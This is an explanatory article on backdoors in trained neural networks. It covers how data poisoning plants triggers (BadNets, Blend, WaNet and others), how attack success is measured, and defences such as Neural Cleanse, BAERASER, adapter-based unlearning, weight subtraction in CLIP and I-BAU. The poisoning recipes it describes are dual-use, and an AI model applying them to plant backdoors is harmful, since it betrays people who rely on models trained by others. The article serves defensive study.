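# Erasing backdoors from trained neural networks by neuron perturbation and targeted unlearning

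## What is a backdoor in a trained model, and what counts as erasing it?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its user expects. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A backdoor in an image classifier usually makes it misclassify pictures that contain the trigger as a class the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. Users are at risk because training a large network takes a great deal of computing, so many of them pay a third party to do it or download a finished network, and in both cases somebody else controls the training.

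Some methods for repairing a network that may contain a backdoor look for the neurons that carry it and remove them. Others train the network to answer correctly under the worst perturbation that a search can find. Still others estimate the trigger, then train the network to ignore it.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) planted a backdoor in a network that recognises American traffic signs. They pasted a yellow square roughly the size of a Post-it note on the lower part of the stop signs in training images, changed the labels from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained the network on these images together with the ordinary ones. Researchers call this kind of tampering poisoning.

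Ordinary training is enough to create the backdoor. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. Each poisoned image shows a stop sign with a yellow square on it, labeled "speed limit". Only the square distinguishes these images from the clean stop signs, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to answer "speed limit" whenever the square is present. The clean stop signs remain in the data with their correct labels, so the network also learns the ordinary task.

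The poisoned network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell more than the average, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a second network whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. A user who checked the accuracy for each class and knew what an honestly trained network should score might have become suspicious. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, there was almost nothing to notice, since the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

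A patch trigger turns a clean image x into x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, where p is the pattern, m is a mask that gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0.

The attacker also chooses a rule for the labels. In an all-to-one attack, the model assigns every triggered image to the same target class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each class to the next one, so a triggered 3 becomes a 4. A defender who searches an all-to-all model for a pattern that sends every image to one class is unlikely to find the trigger, because the trigger has a different target for each class.

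### The attacks that defenders test against

Experiments on repair often use the same few attacks, which differ in what the trigger looks like, whether the attacker changes the labels, and whether the same trigger is used for all images.

- BadNets is the patch attack just described: a small fixed pattern in one place, with changed labels.
- Blend mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, computed α·k + (1 − α)·x, where k is the overlay (a cartoon cat, for instance) and α sets its strength. They found that 115 poisoned images could be enough for a success rate above 80% on a face-recognition system with some 600,000 training images.
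- SIG adds faint sinusoidal stripes to images of the target class only and leaves their labels alone. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, paid for the correct labels with volume: on handwritten digits the attack weakened quickly when they altered less than 20% of the target class.
- Clean-label attacks in general keep every label correct, so that a person who inspects the data sees nothing wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the BadNets patch mostly fails under this restriction, because the network can recognise the pictures without it. They therefore distorted the poisoned images slightly to make them hard to classify, which pushes the network towards the trigger.
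- WaNet bends the image a little with a fixed, smooth warp and adds no content. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, also trained the network to give correct answers under other, random warps, so that only the attacker's own warp sets off the backdoor. In their inspection test the warped images fooled people 38.6% of the time, against 8.7% for patches.
- The input-aware attack computes a different trigger for each image with a second network. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained the classifier to ignore a trigger made for another picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 99.32% of triggered images went to the target class, and 88.16% of images with a mismatched trigger kept their correct class.

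The last two attacks need an attacker who runs the training. For the others, access to the training data is enough.

### What the defender has

The defender in this literature has the trained network, including its weights, and a small clean set of trusted, correctly labelled examples. The defender does not have the training data, has never seen the trigger and does not know whether the network has a backdoor.

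Even a crude check can help find poisoned images if the defender has the training data. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, ranked a training set of 50,000 by how badly each image fitted its label, and found about 20 of the 100 poisoned images among the worst 300. Someone who downloads only the trained model cannot do this. Testing the model on clean images does not help either, because the attacker made sure it would pass.

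The size of the clean set varies, but 5% of the training data is a common choice, which for CIFAR-10 means 2,500 images. In *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) accept a trusted set as a standard assumption but object to drawing it from the training data, which people who download a model rarely have. A fairer test would use similar images from elsewhere. They also found that most papers do not discuss how a defence affects a model without a backdoor. This omission is serious for repair, because a defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor will sometimes repair one that does not.

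### How to measure a backdoor and its repair

Nearly all experiments on repair measure clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. ASR is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, excluding images that originally belonged to that class.

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 pictures, 1,000 in each of ten classes, and the target class is "airplane". If a backdoored network classifies 9,400 of the unmodified pictures correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. ASR is the share of the 9,000 non-airplane pictures that the network calls airplanes when the trigger is added. If it calls 8,910 of them airplanes, ASR is 99%. After a repair, the network might classify 9,250 unmodified pictures correctly and call 270 of the triggered ones airplanes, for a clean accuracy of 92.5% and an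 ASR of 3%. Airplanes are excluded from ASR because a network with no backdoor would recognise most of them, which would give it an ASR of about 10%.

A model with a low ASR can still misclassify triggered images. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks against many defences under common conditions, therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model puts in their original class. In the example, 7,200 of the 9,000 triggered images might return to their original class, a robust accuracy of 80%. Another 270 still go to "airplane", and the remaining 1,530 land in some third class. The attacker no longer controls the answer for those 1,530, but the trigger still makes the model misclassify them. Across four datasets, Wu and colleagues found that the share of triggered images landing in a third class was smallest on CIFAR-10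 and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

They also combine the changes in ASR and clean accuracy into one score, the defence effectiveness rate. To calculate it, add 1 to the drop in ASR, subtract the drop in clean accuracy, and divide by 2, counting an increase in either as a drop of zero. The repair above scores (1 + 0.96 − 0.015) / 2, or about 0.97. Scores need careful interpretation because a method that changes nothing gets 0.5. A repair that makes a network answer "cat" to every picture would bring ASR to zero and clean accuracy to 10%, but would still score 0.575.

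### The parts of a network and the basic repairs

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Its output is called its activation. Image classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, in which a layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter produces one channel, a map of where in the picture the filter responds. All positions in a channel share the same weights, so work on repair usually treats a whole channel as one neuron. Many networks also use batch normalisation, which brings each channel's activations to a common mean and spread and then applies a learned scale and offset. The mean and spread used to normalise the activations come from the current batch of images during training and from stored averages afterwards.

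Pruning a neuron means setting its weights to zero, so that it contributes nothing. Fine-tuning means training an existing network further, usually briefly, on new data. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to raise the loss as much as possible within a fixed size limit. Unlike triggers, adversarial perturbations also work on networks that nobody has tampered with.

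Fine-tuning on the clean set is the simplest repair and serves as a baseline in experiments. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuning on 5% of the training data lowered ASR from 99.04% to 37.36% on average across six attacks, but left it at 75.08% against a clean-label attack. How much of the network the defender retrains also matters. Gu and colleagues retrained only the last layers of a poisoned American traffic-sign classifier on clean images of Swedish signs, and the trigger still cut the new classifier's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

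Li and colleagues proposed neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network to serve as a teacher. It then trains the original on the clean set while pulling its attention maps (summaries of where in the image each block of layers responds most) towards the teacher's. Average ASR fell to 7.22%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. However, Li and colleagues set the strength of the pull separately for each attack, which a defender who does not know the attack could not do. They also tested fine-pruning, which removes neurons that show little activity on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. It left an average ASR of 67.00% on their small network.

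### Why every defence has to assume something

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that every defence must make assumptions about the data or the attack. They reason that a trigger is a feature like any other, meaning a property of some images that helps to predict a label, and that nothing in the data marks it as malicious.

Two cases support the argument. The first adds computer-generated hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and leaves the labels unchanged. The trained classifier then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. But a cat with a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag it. The second case changes no training data. Adding a tennis ball to an image is enough to make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball",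 so by most definitions the tennis ball is a backdoor, even though nobody planted it.

Khaddaj and colleagues group existing defences by their assumptions and describe how each assumption can fail. Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal representation, which an attacker who knows of the defence can prevent. Others assume that the trigger has a certain form, such as being small, so they miss the hat. A third group assumes that poisoned examples do not help accuracy on clean ones, which is false for well-made clean-label attacks. The last group assumes that every important natural feature occurs in more examples than the attacker can poison, but many useful features in real data are rare. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which an additional training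 example changes the model's output most. They reason that a stronger natural feature would make a better backdoor than the attacker's.

The argument is about sorting training data, but a defender who has only the weights is no better off. A channel that responds to tennis balls and makes the answer "tennis ball" more likely works in the same way as one that responds to a yellow square and makes "speed limit" more likely. Pruning methods assume that backdoor neurons react differently from the rest to some test. Methods that reconstruct the trigger assume it has a certain form, often a single patch that works on all images, and WaNet and the input-aware attack violate that assumption. Training against worst-case disturbances requires a limit on their size. Each method can work well when its assumption holds, but a good result against BadNets is weak evidence that it will stop an attack that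 breaks the assumption.

### Two meanings of "erased"

Researchers use "erase" for two different outcomes. In the weaker sense, the known trigger no longer works, so ASR falls to about the level of a clean network while clean accuracy is maintained. In the stronger sense, the weights no longer contain the link from trigger to target class that the poisoned training built. A low ASR establishes only the weaker outcome, since a network can keep the link in a form too weak to change its answer to that particular trigger. Li and colleagues state their goal as erasing the trigger from the model, but their main results are ASR and clean accuracy, which test the weaker claim. Robust accuracy is a stricter measure, but it also covers only one known trigger. Evidence for the stronger claim has to come from other tests, such as retraining the repaired network on a few poisoned examples to see whether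 it learns the backdoor faster than a clean network would.

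## How does unlearning a reconstructed trigger work?

A defender who had the trigger could easily repair the network by stamping the trigger on clean images, keeping the correct labels and training the network a little longer. In the traffic-sign example, the yellow square would then appear on every kind of sign, each with its correct label, so the network would lower its loss by ignoring the square. But the defender first has to estimate the trigger from the network. Researchers call this estimate a "reconstructed trigger" and the extra training "unlearning".

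### Searching for a trigger, class by class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In a clean network, a single change that makes every image classify as "airplane" has to be large, because cats, ships and trucks differ from airplanes in many ways. If "airplane" is the target class of a backdoor, the attacker's small trigger is enough. The smallest change that works for the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger, and it should be much smaller than the change any other class requires.

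To measure this, the defender takes each class t in turn, treats it as if it were the target, and searches for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise the following quantity, averaged over the clean images x:

ℓ(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The expression inside f is the earlier formula for a patch trigger. The network is f, and its weights stay fixed during the search. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives class t a high probability. The size of the mask, ‖m‖₁, is the sum of its values, so a mask that fully covers 16 pixels has size 16. The number λ sets how strongly the search penalizes large masks. If λ is too low, the mask spreads over the picture, and if it is too high, the search finds no working trigger. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger sends more than 99% of the clean images to class t.

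The reconstructed trigger is usually a compressed version of the attacker's. For a 4 × 4 white square on handwritten digits, the reconstructed mask had size 12.0 instead of 16, and for a 24 × 24 square on photographs of faces, it had size 171 instead of 576. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The network may not have learned the exact shape and colour of the trigger, and the penalty on size removes pixels that the backdoor does not need.

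Computing time grows with the number of classes, since each needs its own search. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 people, a search took 14.6 seconds on average, or 5.2 hours for all classes on one graphics card. On larger networks, a full scan could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of classes by mask size settles after about ten optimisation steps, so they stopped every search early, then finished only those for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and 100 random classes for comparison. This cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still identified the target class. A backdoor that works only on images of one source class takes longer to find, because the defender has to search every pair of source and target, which multiplies the computing time by the number of classes.

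### Picking out the abnormally small mask

The search returns a trigger for every class, so the defender needs a rule for deciding which one is suspicious. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. The defender finds the median mask size, then the median distance of the mask sizes from it. Multiplying this distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by this scaled value. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

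Suppose a network has ten classes and the searches return masks of size 76, 58, 70, 14, 80, 66, 54, 72, 78 and 62.

1. The median is 68, halfway between 66 and 70.
2. The distances from 68, in order of size, are 2, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 10, 12, 14 and 54. Their median is 9.
3. The scaled deviation is 9 × 1.4826, or about 13.3.
4. The class with the mask of size 14 has an index of 54 / 13.3, or about 4.0, so the defender flags it. The next smallest mask, 54, has an index of about 1.0.

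The test depends on most classes being clean. Suppose instead that the attacker had planted backdoors for five of the ten classes, with masks of 14, 15, 16, 18 and 19, and that the clean classes had masks of 70, 72, 76, 78 and 80. The median would fall to 44.5 and the scaled deviation would rise to 43. The smallest mask would have an index of 0.7, so the defender would flag nothing.

Wang and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored network had an index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2. The test also wrongly flagged 23 classes in the network with 1,283 people and one in another face-recognition network, but unlearning those as well lowered clean accuracy by less than 1%.

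On a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, the test became unreliable once more than eight classes had their own backdoor. It also failed when the white square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, because the target's mask was then as large as the others. The searches still worked with many targets. When Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor for each of the 43 classes and then unlearned all the reconstructed triggers, the average ASR fell to 2.83%. So a defender needs to assume that the attacker targets few classes only to find the target, and can skip that step by unlearning the reconstructed trigger for every class.

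A class can also have several triggers. When nine white squares in different positions all led to the same class, one round of search and unlearning removed only one of them. Three rounds reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%.

An unusually small mask also does not prove that a network has a backdoor. *UMA* (Zhao, Li and Chen, 2024) points out that the search can return a universal adversarial pattern, which exploits the natural features of the class. Unlearning such a pattern could leave the real backdoor in place.

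### Unlearning compared with pruning

To repair a network, Wang and colleagues took a random 10% of the original training data, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those images, kept all the labels correct, and trained the network for one pass through this set. For the traffic signs, the set had about 3,500 images, some 700 of them stamped. For the network trained on photographs of 65 public figures, they used all 5,850 training images because there were so few.

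Four of the six networks had a BadNets backdoor with a white square as the trigger. The other two had backdoors from the Trojan attack, which needs no access to the original training data and uses a trigger designed to strongly excite chosen neurons. For comparison, Wang and colleagues repeated the repair with the attacker's real trigger, and again with clean images only.

| Network | ASR before | ASR after, reconstructed trigger | ASR after, real trigger | ASR after, clean images only | Clean accuracy, before and after (reconstructed trigger) |
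|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% | 98.54% → 97.69% |
| German traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% | 96.51% → 92.91% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% | 97.50% → 97.90% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% | 95.69% → 97.38% |
| Trojan attack, square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% | 70.80% → 79.20% |
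| Trojan attack, watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 71.40% → 78.80% |

For the four BadNets networks, the stamped images were needed to remove the backdoor, since the same amount of training on clean images alone left ASR above 93%. For the Trojan networks, training on clean images alone achieved most or all of the reduction in ASR. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan attack depends on a few finely tuned neurons that ordinary training easily disturbs. The largest loss of clean accuracy, 3.6 points on traffic signs, probably comes from retraining on a small sample rather than from the trigger, because clean images alone lowered accuracy even further, to 92.02%.

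The defender can also use the reconstructed trigger to prune the network. They run clean images through it with and without the trigger, rank the neurons of one layer by how much more active the trigger makes them, and set their outputs to zero in that order until the trigger stops working. Pruning takes less computation than unlearning because it needs no training. On the traffic signs, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the attack success rate close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 points. Activating the top 1% of neurons had been enough to set off the backdoor, but pruning only those would not have stopped it, because lower-ranked neurons could also set it off.

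The results depended heavily on which layer was pruned. In the network that recognizes 1,283 people, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, and pruning it until ASR reached 1.6% lowered clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better. On all four BadNets networks, it reduced ASR to below 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points, while removing at most 8% of the neurons.

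Pruning failed on the Trojan network with the square trigger. After Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger succeeded only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. The two triggers caused the same wrong answer through mostly different neurons. Of the neurons that ranked in the top 1% for either trigger, only about a tenth ranked there for both, compared with 58% to 89% in the BadNets networks. A defender would have seen only the 10.1% and might have concluded that the repair had worked. Unlearning reduced the attacker's trigger's success rate to 3.70% in the same network, presumably because training can adjust any weight, not just those of neurons that the reconstructed trigger activates.

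### Unlearning by reversing the training

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, change both steps. Their method, BAERASER, does not look for a single mask and pattern. For each class it trains several small generator networks that turn random noise into patterns, which the defender adds to clean images. A generator G minimises

max(0, ε − F(x + G(δ))ₜ) − η·H

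where δ is the random noise, F(·)ₜ is the probability that the backdoored network gives to class t, and ε is a threshold between 0 and 1. H estimates how varied the generator's patterns are, and η sets the weight of that variety. Once the pattern pushes the probability of class t above ε, the first term is zero and the generator gains only by producing more varied patterns. Generators with different values of ε cover patterns of different strengths. The defender keeps the patterns of every class for which ASR exceeds a set level. There is no test for unusually small masks, so the method does not require that few classes are targets.

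Liu and colleagues justify keeping these patterns by arguing that an adversarial perturbation works on only one image, so a pattern that works on a whole batch must be a trigger. This argument is weak because universal adversarial patterns also work on many images.

The unlearning step reverses the way the backdoor was learned. Liu and colleagues move the weights in the direction that raises the loss on triggered images paired with the target class, a technique called gradient ascent. The loss they minimise is

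α[ℓ(F(x_c), y_c) − ℓ(F(x_b), t)] + β Σₖ ωₖ |θₖ − θₖ⁰|

Here x_c is a clean image with its correct label y_c, x_b is an image with a recovered pattern, and t is the class that the pattern leads to. The minus sign makes the network less likely to predict t. The last term sums over all the network's weights, where θₖ is a weight's current value, θₖ⁰ is its value before the repair, and ωₖ is larger for weights that strongly affect the loss on clean images. The numbers α and β balance unlearning against this penalty. Some restraint is necessary because the cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training could keep increasing it indefinitely at the expense of everything else the network has learned.

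Unlike Neural Cleanse, this method never trains the network on correct labels for triggered images. When a picture of a cat contains the trigger, the network learns that "airplane" is the wrong label, but not that "cat" is the right one.

Liu and colleagues tested BAERASER on four image datasets, using clean images equal to 5% of the data. They tested it against BadNets, the Trojan attack and IMC, a stronger attack that borrows techniques from adversarial perturbations. On the two easiest datasets, average ASR fell from over 99% to about 1%, with less than one point of clean accuracy lost. On CIFAR-10, ASR fell from 99.26% to 8.18%, but clean accuracy fell by 9.2 points, from 83.92% to 74.71%. On CIFAR-100, ASR fell to 7.68% and clean accuracy fell from 54.78% to 48.28%. The average loss of clean accuracy over the four datasets was 4.3 points.

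The most informative baseline is ordinary fine-tuning with recovered triggers, since it isolates the effect of gradient ascent. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 trigger, fine-tuning left an ASR of 9.52% and BAERASER 7.96%. Against the Trojan attack with the same trigger size, fine-tuning left 58.21% and BAERASER 8.65%. So gradient ascent appears to help mainly against attacks that ordinary fine-tuning does not undo. The Trojan result conflicts with that of Wang and colleagues, who found Trojan networks easy to repair. The two groups used different networks and different ways of recovering the trigger.

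The balance between α and β also affects both ASR and clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the Trojan attack, a weak penalty left an ASR of 4.36% and a clean accuracy of 62.81%, while a strong one left 30.39% and 75.63%, respectively. A defender can measure clean accuracy but not the ASR of the real trigger, so they have to choose the balance without knowing how well it removes the backdoor.

### Unlearning in a small adapter

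Retraining every weight on a small clean set can damage a network. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, therefore freeze the network and train a low-rank adapter, a small correction added to a layer's weights. The adapter adds the product BA of two narrow matrices to the layer's weight matrix W, so training adjusts between 8,000 and 16,000 numbers instead of millions.

The method uses the same kind of adapter to look for the target class. For each class, it trains an adapter towards that class and measures how large the resulting change is compared with the network's weights, W, and how closely its direction matches that of W. The reasoning is that a backdoored network already contains a strong route to the target class, so moving further towards it should take a small change in a direction the weights already have. The method runs this test once with clean images of the class and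 once with images synthesised from the network. If both runs pick the same class, it unlearns only that class. Otherwise, it unlearns a small group of classes.

Identifying the target class accurately limits the damage to the network. In one BadNets test, unlearning only the true target lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points, while unlearning all ten classes lowered it by 17.4. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the adapter method ranked the true target first in 86.7% of cases, compared with 35.1% for Neural Cleanse, which Arazzi and Nocera describe as weak against WaNet's warps. But 20% is a high poisoning rate, and when they lowered it to 1% on CIFAR-10, the classes they selected for unlearning included the true target only 42% of the time.

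After choosing a class, they reconstruct its trigger with the same objective as Neural Cleanse and choose the repair by the size of the mask. If the mask is compact, as it was in about 71% of the settings, they train the adapter on clean images stamped with the trigger and labeled correctly. If the mask is large and diffuse, they conclude that the search has failed to capture the trigger and fine-tune briefly on clean images instead. They argue that a trigger spread over the whole image overlaps with features that clean images also use, so ordinary training should weaken it.

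Among backdoored networks whose target class had been identified correctly, average ASR after repair was 19.9% and the median was 9.7%. Average clean accuracy was 78.2%. NAD had a lower average ASR, 12.7%, but its clean accuracy was 64.5%. It ran on only two of the four network types, so the averages cover different sets of networks. The results showed no clear pattern by trigger type. On CIFAR-100, the repair left an ASR of 46.1% for the BadNets patch, the most compact trigger, and 7.3% for Blend, which covers the whole image.

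The size of the mask is also an unreliable guide to the trigger's form. Narcissus is a clean-label attack that spreads a faint perturbation over the entire image. In an appendix, Arazzi and Nocera report that the search on networks with this backdoor returned a compact mask of about 30 to 50 pixels out of 1,024 for every class. They also report that the target's mask was the sixth smallest of ten in one network and the ninth smallest in another. Their main text describes the same masks as large and diffuse. If the appendix is right, a full-image trigger can be mistaken for a patch, and the mask does not indicate which class is the target.

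When the two versions of their search disagree, they unlearn each candidate class in turn and keep the repair that sharply lowers the attack success rate (ASR). In one Narcissus network, unlearning the true target lowered ASR by 54 points, while unlearning any of the other three candidates had no effect. The defender in their scenario has never seen the trigger and can't measure that drop, so the results that depend on this step are better than that defender could count on.

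The method left three-quarters of 48 backdoor-free networks unchanged. Repairing the others lowered their clean accuracy by 2.7 points on average and by at most 4.7.

### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, work with CLIP, a large model trained to match images with captions. Their method first trains the backdoor in more deeply. They take the backdoored weights θ_b and fine-tune them on a small set of triggered images labelled with the target class, which gives new weights θ_{b+t}. The difference between the two is an estimate of the direction in which the weights move when the model learns the backdoor:

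τ = θ_{b+t} − θ_b

They then move the original weights the opposite way, to θ_b − ατ, and choose the number α by trying several values.

This works only if the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities correspond to separate directions in weight space, so that moving along one leaves the other mostly unchanged. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this by splitting the weight change from the original model to the backdoored one into a trigger part and a remainder. Over a broad range of strengths, the trigger part mainly affected images with the trigger, and the remainder mainly affected clean images.

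With the trigger known, unlearning with 2,000 triggered images lowered ASR from above 91% to below 2% for BadNets, Blend and WaNet on three datasets. The models kept about 95% or more of their clean accuracy. A vector computed on a backdoored ImageNet model also lowered ASR from 91.20% to 0.99% in a model trained on photographs of scenes, which had the same patch but a different target class. Transferring a Blend vector in the same way reduced clean accuracy more, from 74.81% to 62.91%.

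When the trigger is unknown, Abdelraheem and colleagues use DECREE, an existing tool that searches for a small pattern that makes the model's image encoder produce similar outputs for all images stamped with it. DECREE needs no class labels, so it runs one search instead of one per class. They stamp the recovered pattern on images, check which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes the model now predicts, and presume that class is the target. They then use images with the recovered pattern to compute the direction, and subtract it.

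They noticed that the real trigger kept getting weaker even after the recovered one had stopped working. They therefore keep increasing α for about ten more steps, and stop earlier if clean accuracy falls below 90% of its starting value. A defender can measure both clean accuracy and whether the recovered trigger still works, but the evidence that going further helps comes from attacks whose triggers the researchers knew.

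| Attack on CLIP | ASR before | ASR after gradient ascent | ASR after subtraction | Clean accuracy, before and after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.48% | 8.30% | 0.33% | 61.69% → 60.29% |
| Blend | 99.67% | 76.40% | 0.90% | 61.39% → 55.56% |
| WaNet | 93.12% | 35.67% | 0.64% | 61.32% → 56.85% |

Both repairs in the table used the patterns recovered by DECREE, and gradient ascent did much worse. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one or two passes of gradient ascent with the real trigger could match subtraction, but that further passes often caused clean accuracy to collapse. Their version of gradient ascent had no penalty like the one in BAERASER. In a larger CLIP model, subtraction with recovered patterns left an ASR of 15.28% for BadNets and 1.20% or less for the other two attacks, this time keeping clean accuracy above 98% of its starting value.

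The method still depends on recovering a usable trigger pattern. DECREE does not detect the backdoor left by BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its patch specifically for CLIP, so Abdelraheem and colleagues report results for BadCLIP only with the real trigger. With that trigger, subtraction lowered BadCLIP's attack success rate in the larger model from 99.97% to 0.14%.

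## How does I-BAU train a model against triggers it has not seen?

*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU). The method looks for a single change to the inputs that makes the network misclassify the clean set, trains the network to answer correctly despite that change, and repeats. The attacker's trigger is one such change, so a network that withstands the worst of them should also withstand the trigger. Methods that reconstruct a trigger have to assume what it looks like, and most also have to find the class it leads to. I-BAU does not search for a class.

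### The minimax problem

The defender holds n clean images xᵢ with labels yᵢ and looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ), where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, L is the loss on one image, and δ is a perturbation with one value for each value in the image. C limits the size of δ, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and looks for the δ that raises the average loss most. The outer step changes the weights to lower the loss under that δ.

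I-BAU adds the same perturbation δ to every image because a trigger has to work on nearly all of them. Adversarial training, the usual way to harden a network against adversarial perturbations, instead finds the perturbation that most increases the loss for each image separately (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*), so each perturbation can exploit features specific to that image. A shared perturbation is easier for the network to resist, because the loss under it can never exceed the loss under the worst perturbation for each image.

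The inner step raises the loss for the correct label because the defender does not know the attacker's target. It can therefore also find all-to-all triggers, which have no single target class but still raise this loss. The search runs once for all classes, so it takes no longer when there are more of them.

Zeng and colleagues set C, the limit on the perturbation's size, to 10 for images whose values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of this size changes each by 0.18, which is easy to see. They tested several limits on German traffic signs with a Trojan watermark of size 8.7. Limits above the trigger's size gave a low ASR and reduced clean accuracy only slightly, so Zeng and colleagues recommend a large limit. However, I-BAU barely changed clean accuracy on the traffic signs but did change it on CIFAR-10, so the advice may not carry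 over.

"Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient" describes reconstructing a trigger and then unlearning it as a special case of the minimax problem. Neural Cleanse also finds a harmful change to the input and trains the network to resist it, but it treats these as separate steps and ignores that the most harmful change depends on the weights. The comparison is only approximate, because Neural Cleanse lowers the loss for a chosen class, penalises the size of a mask and replaces pixels, whereas I-BAU raises the loss for the correct class, sets a fixed limit on the size of the change and adds values to pixels.

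### Why simple alternation was unstable

The obvious way to solve the problem is to find one perturbation that fools the network on most images, train against it, and repeat. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for finding such a perturbation, v. It starts from v = 0 and goes through a set of images. For each image x, if the network still gives x + v its original label, the algorithm computes the smallest further change that moves x + v into another class, adds that change to v, and shrinks v back to the size limit if necessary. It stops when v changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

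The resulting perturbations are strong even on networks without a backdoor. On six ImageNet classifiers, a perturbation of at most 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale changed the predicted labels of 78% to 94% of the images not used in the search. In one network, most of the altered images were assigned to a few dominant classes, although the search had not targeted any class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried to remove this weakness by further training. They computed ten universal perturbations for one network, added them to about half the training images and trained for five more passes. A newly computed perturbation still fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%, and after a second round the rate was 80.0%. The inner step of I-BAU can therefore find a harmful perturbation that is not the trigger.

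Zeng and colleagues ran the simple alternation 20 times on a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor. The ASR varied widely between runs, and within a run it fell slowly and erratically. One reason they give is that the search adds up perturbations computed for single images, which can cancel each other. The other is that the outer step takes the gradient of the loss at the perturbation just found, as if that perturbation would stay the worst one when the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut in adversarial training, but Zeng and colleagues argue that it does not apply here, because the search does not reach the maximum and the theorem holds only for convex losses.

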